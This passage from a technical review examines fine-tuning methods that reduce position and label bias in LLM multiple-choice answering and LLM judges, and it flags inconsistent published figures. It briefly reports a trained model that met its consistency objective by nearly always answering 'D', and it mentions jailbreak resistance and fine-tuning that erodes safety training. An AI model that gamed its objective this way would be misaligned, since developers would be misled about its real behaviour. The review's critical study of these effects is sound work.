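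Qian and colleagues attribute this consistency to the panel discussion, but they give no swap results for untrained Qwen3-14B or for the same model trained without the discussion. The trained model may be more consistent simply because it is more accurate, since accurate judges change their verdicts less often when the order is swapped. Some of their other figures conflict. On RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to subtle errors, they report that the model is right in both orders on 89.5% of the pairs, although they put its accuracy at 87.5%.

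## Transfer, side effects and remaining bias after training

Most of the gains described so far were measured on tests that resemble the training data. Developers will also use the fine-tuned model on other material, and the training may have changed more than the model's response to order.

### New questions in the same format

Brown and McIlroy trained two Llama 2 models on set-based MMLU prompts, which hide the order of the options, and then tested them on 9,741 questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,582 from ARC. Option order can't affect the answers to set-based prompts on any dataset, so stability was certain to carry over and only accuracy was in doubt.

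Accuracy on set-based prompts rose on both datasets. On CommonsenseQA it exceeded the untrained models' "best-of-2" accuracy, which counts a question as right if the model answers it correctly in either the printed or the reversed order. Brown and McIlroy report similar improvements on ARC.

This is a good result for accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about bias than it seems. Always picking the better of the untrained model's two answers would only equal best-of-2, so a model that beats best-of-2 has learned something besides ignoring order, probably how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. The main comparison also includes results on ordinary prompts only for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would be more consistent on a normal list of options.

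### A better bias score and worse answers

Guda and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce PBM, the variance of each option's probability across different orders of the options, and tested them on question sets not used in training. They conclude that the training generally transfers well. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on ARC, they report that accuracy on the other three sets rose by an average of 22% and the rate of changed answers fell by 65%.

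Guda and colleagues' individual results contradict their published averages. The ARC-trained model lost accuracy on all three sets, by an average of 21%, and its rate of changed answers rose by 21%. The published averages seem to come from the wrong models. When Guda and colleagues trained Llama separately on TeleQnA, MedMCQA and QASC and tested each version on the set it was trained on, accuracy changed by −15.6%, −13.1% and +94.5%, an average of 22%. Averaging such same-set results reproduces all eight published accuracy averages, so none of them is evidence of transfer.

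Guda and colleagues report a more than 200-fold rise in CKLD for Qwen trained on MedMCQA, but the rise comes from a row whose values are shifted one column to the left. They suggest that greater consistency may have caused it.

Across all 12 transfers of the Llama model, PBM fell every time and so did accuracy. The rate of changed answers rose in nine. The worst results were on QASC, the science questions with eight options:

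| Llama trained on | PBM on QASC | Changed answers | RStd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0046 | 65.4% | 0.20 | 48.9% |
| MedMCQA | 0.0009 | 90.4% | 0.30 | 24.4% |
| ARC | 0.0020 | 89.2% | 0.30 | 24.0% |
| TeleQnA | 0.0012 | 99.5% | 0.33 | 13.7% |
| QASC itself | 0.0026 | 12.6% | 0.01 | 95.1% |

By PBM alone, the MedMCQA-trained model looks like the best of the five. It changes nine answers in ten when the options are reversed.

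PBM can improve while behaviour gets worse, because PBM measures how far the probabilities move between orders, whereas the answer depends only on which option is more probable. Suppose a model choosing between two options has a content preference of 1.0 in log-odds and a bias of 0.8 from label and position. The preferred option gets a probability of 0.86 in one order and 0.55 in the other, so the model chooses it both times, and the PBM is 0.024. Now suppose training reduces the content preference to 0.1 and the bias to 0.2. The probabilities become 0.57 and 0.48. The PBM falls to 0.002, but the answer now changes with the order.

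The TeleQnA-trained model seems to pick the same label almost every time. A model that always picked the same one of eight labels would score about 12.5% and change every answer when the options were reversed. Its recall would be 1 for that label and 0 for the other seven, which gives an RStd of 0.33. The trained model is close to all three figures. If content played no part in its choices, a PBM of 0.0012 would mean that the favoured label had a probability of about 0.22 and each of the others about 0.11.

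The number of options may explain why the losses were largest on QASC. MedMCQA and ARC have four options and TeleQnA at most five, so training on them never evened out the probabilities of labels 6 to 8. On the other three datasets, Llama's losses after transfer were much smaller, between 1.6 and 8.4 points.

Similarly, training Qwen2.5-3B on ARC cut its accuracy on QASC from 89.5% to 30.1%, but this time the PBM also rose. In the model's other 11 transfers, accuracy changed by −6.2 to +1.4 points.

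Phi-2 did better, and often gained accuracy on sets it had not trained on. But several of its rows are nearly identical for different training sets, which looks like a copying error. Two of Llama's QASC-trained results also repeat its ARC-trained ones. The failures on QASC don't depend on those rows, so anyone who uses this kind of training should measure accuracy and changed answers on the kind of questions the model will be used for.

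### From exam questions to judging

Xue and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method, which teaches a model to connect each label with its content, only on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They suggested that it could also remove position bias from models that label preferences, but left that to future work. Zheng and colleagues later tested this in their work on permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO). They adapted Xue and colleagues' method to pairs of responses and gave it the same training budget as their other trained baselines. The table shows scores in per cent before and after training.

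| Model | PreferenceBench: accuracy | PreferenceBench: consistency | MT-Bench: accuracy | MT-Bench: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 → 54.3 | 22.6 → 37.1 | 59.6 → 76.1 | 25.2 → 84.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 → 77.7 | 70.2 → 64.2 | 71.2 → 75.1 | 56.3 → 83.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9 → 89.3 | 85.1 → 90.6 | 78.5 → 79.4 | 83.4 → 86.5 |

All three models improved on MT-Bench, but the two smaller ones lost accuracy on PreferenceBench. Llama became more consistent on PreferenceBench but less accurate. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose slightly, from 22.1% to 25.7%, while the share it judged consistently but incorrectly rose from 0.5% to 11.4%.

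As on JudgeBench, unreadable verdicts may account for part of Llama's loss. Its other two scores imply an accuracy of 57.2%, which is 2.9 points above the reported figure, and that gap is nearly half of the drop. Unreadable verdicts can't explain why its preference for one label survived on PreferenceBench, where its RStd barely changed, from 0.386 to 0.383. On MT-Bench, its RStd fell from 0.364 to 0.061.

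The grading criteria in PreferenceBench's prompts might explain the difference, since the open-ended chat prompts used in training are more like MT-Bench's. But training Llama with ordinary GRPO on pairs from the same source greatly improved its accuracy on PreferenceBench, so the training material can't be the whole reason.

The method was originally used on multiple-choice questions, but its gains there were mostly small. Llama's consistency rose by half a point on ARC and 0.2 points on TinyMMLU, but by 9.7 points on GPQA. The developers of a rival method ran the test using their own adaptation of this one, so the losses warrant some caution.

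### From one bias to another

Training against one bias would also reduce others if the model learned a general habit of ignoring irrelevant features of a prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had the model reason through a question with a neutral prompt, then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. The method needs no answer key. The training targeted only sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

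The table shows how much each bias affected the model's answers, in per cent. The control model trained on its own answers to neutral prompts. For position bias, the figure is the share of response pairs for which the model changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places.

| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
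| Example with a wrong answer in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Position | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training reduced biases it did not target by 37% on average, and the control accounts for about a third of that reduction. The training did not reduce position bias, on which the control did one point better. It also did not make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

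Chua and colleagues suggest that position bias was resistant to their training because the prompt contains no biasing text that a model can learn to ignore. They also name a more basic obstacle, which is that their method needs a prompt without the bias to supply the target answer, and every list of options has an order. Liusie and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using an averaged target. Chua and colleagues' result for position bias fits the rest of the evidence, in which the training that reduces position bias nearly always involves reordering the options or hiding their order.

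Later work has extended consistency training to other cues. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and less likely to comply with harmful requests wrapped in special text. They argue that training on the model's own responses avoids the loss of ability that outdated training data can cause. But those responses are a suitable target only if the model already behaves well. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

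Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four consistency training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method trains the model to keep its output text, internal activations, attention patterns or rate of picking the suggested letter the same with and without a cue that suggests an answer. All four made the models less likely to follow this cue, but they had less effect on five other kinds of cue. On Llama, Chua and colleagues' method barely changed the effect of untrained cues.

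The remedy's effect depended on the cue's position in the prompt. During training, the cue always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, the methods based on activations and attention removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect on either model. Chua and colleagues had varied the cue's position in the original recipe, and Gupta and colleagues found that training with cues in several positions changes where the remedy works.

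One method also seems to have produced a strong selection bias. Gemma, trained to pick the suggested letter as often with the cue as without it, answered "D" on 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that always answers "D" meets this training goal, because no suggestion can change its answer. It also looks resistant to any cue that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues used a stricter count that accounts for this preference, the method removed only 18% of the harmful effect of cues placed just after the options, compared with 36% for Chua and colleagues' method. On questions without cues, none of the four methods lowered accuracy by more than five points, so someone checking only accuracy could easily have missed the preference for "D".

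All four methods also suppressed helpful cues about as much as harmful ones. When correcting position bias, this matters more for search results than for multiple-choice tests, where an option's position is unrelated to whether it is correct. A good search engine puts the best document first, so a model that ignores rank loses useful information.

*Treat Bias as Noise* proposes a remedy for the loss of helpful cues. It applies reinforcement learning to examples in which a cue is right half the time, and penalises errors that follow the cue but does not reward agreement with it when it is right. The training used two small Qwen3 models and only a bandwagon cue, which appeals to what most people think. The paper reports that the benefit generalises beyond the training domain and that performance does not drop when the cue is right. Balancing the cue follows the same logic as placing the right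 answer under each letter equally often.

### What perplexity can miss

Brown and McIlroy's check on general language ability was perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is

exp[−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *P*(*xₜ* | earlier tokens)]

where *T* is the number of tokens and *xₜ* is the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

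| Model | Before training | After set-based training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

The base model hardly changed, but the chat model became better at predicting Wikipedia. Chat training had made it worse than the base model at this task, and the new training closed more than a third of the gap. This gain may not be desirable, since Brown and McIlroy say that the fine-tuning may "undo" some of the instruction tuning. Ordinary training on the same questions had most of the same effect, so hiding the order of the options is not the main cause.

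Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles can rule out gross damage to the model's language, but not much else. The articles contain no instructions to follow or harmful requests to refuse. Perplexity also averages over every token, while the difference between refusing a request and complying with it may depend on the first word of the reply. If one token in a thousand fell in probability from 0.9 to 0.01 and the rest stayed the same, the base model's perplexity would rise only from 12.66 to 12.72. Safety is a concern because, as Gupta and colleagues note, earlier work found that even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training.

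Chua and colleagues also used MT-Bench to test how well the model follows instructions. It scored 8.35 before training and 8.41 after. Half of the training examples were general instructions, and without these the score fell to 8.25. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model scored 61.1%, so further training of any kind seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

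Training had one clear side effect. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. A model that has learned to disregard part of what the user writes may do so even when the user wants the text taken literally.

Training against position bias could similarly harm performance on tasks where order matters, such as naming the second option or summarising the first of several documents. Brown and McIlroy's perplexity check doesn't cover such tasks, and Zheng and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and pairs of responses.

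Guda and colleagues chose LoRA partly to avoid such side effects. A developer can attach LoRA's added matrices when the model answers multiple-choice questions and remove them for other tasks, which restores the original model. This protects those tasks, but it doesn't help when the multiple-choice questions differ from the training set, as they do in QASC.

Permanently merging the matrices into the model can change its results. When Gupta and colleagues did this with weights stored at 16-bit precision, the results of 48 of their 51 trained models changed by more than the tolerance they had set in advance. A developer who plans to merge should therefore test the merged model, since its results may differ from those obtained with the separate adapter.

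### Labels and order after permutation-aware training

PA-GRPO's training prompts always change an option's label and position together. To measure the remaining bias, Zheng and colleagues tested the trained Llama-3.1-8B by changing the label and the position separately, much as Wei and colleagues had done with other models. The table shows consistency in per cent.

| Benchmark | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change |
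|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | 67.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| ARC | 95.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 83.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |

On every benchmark except PreferenceBench, the model contradicted itself more often when the order changed than when the labels did. The difference was largest on JudgeBench, where it contradicted itself on 54.5% of pairs after a change of order and 21.0% after a change of labels. Both tests compare an ordinary prompt with one that lists "B" before "A", so the unusual label sequence can't easily explain the difference. Position bias therefore seems to be the larger part of the remaining bias on JudgeBench.

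The third column suggests why so much of the bias remained after training. If the model's label and position preferences favoured the same response, changing both the labels and the order should cause more contradictions than changing either alone. On JudgeBench, changing both produced a contradiction rate of 41.7%, lower than changing the order alone. A preference for one position is therefore probably offset in part by a preference against the label that usually goes with it.

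PA-GRPO does not train the model to remove such an offset because its training prompts, like those in the corn example, reveal only *t* + *p*, the sum of the label and position effects. A model with a *p* of 1.2 and a *t* of −1.2 would receive the full consistency reward, just like a model with neither bias. Training that also included lists running from B to A would expose the offset, because the reward would then depend on *t* and *p* separately. For a pair of responses, this would take four prompts instead of two.

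PreferenceBench shows the strongest sign of cancellation. Changing only the labels caused contradictions on 37.2% of pairs and changing only the order on 33.1%, but changing both did so on just 12.8%. Another possible explanation is that the model handles lists that start with "B" badly. Such lists make up half the prompts in the label-only and order-only tests. Accuracy was about 75% in each of these tests, compared with 86.2% on the ordinary prompts, which implies an accuracy of only about 63% on the lists that start with "B".

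Zheng and colleagues didn't run the separate tests on the untrained model, so it is impossible to tell whether training reduced the position bias on JudgeBench, left it unchanged, or increased it while the label preference grew and offset it.

Offsetting position bias with token bias does no harm if the first answer is always labeled "A". The offset could fail if someone changed the labels to "Response 1" and "Response 2" or removed them, because the token bias would no longer cancel the position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested the trained model with a thoroughly rewritten prompt, though it still labeled the answers A and B. The model's RStd stayed low, rising from 0.019 to 0.025 on MT-Bench and falling from 0.092 to 0.086 on JudgeBench.
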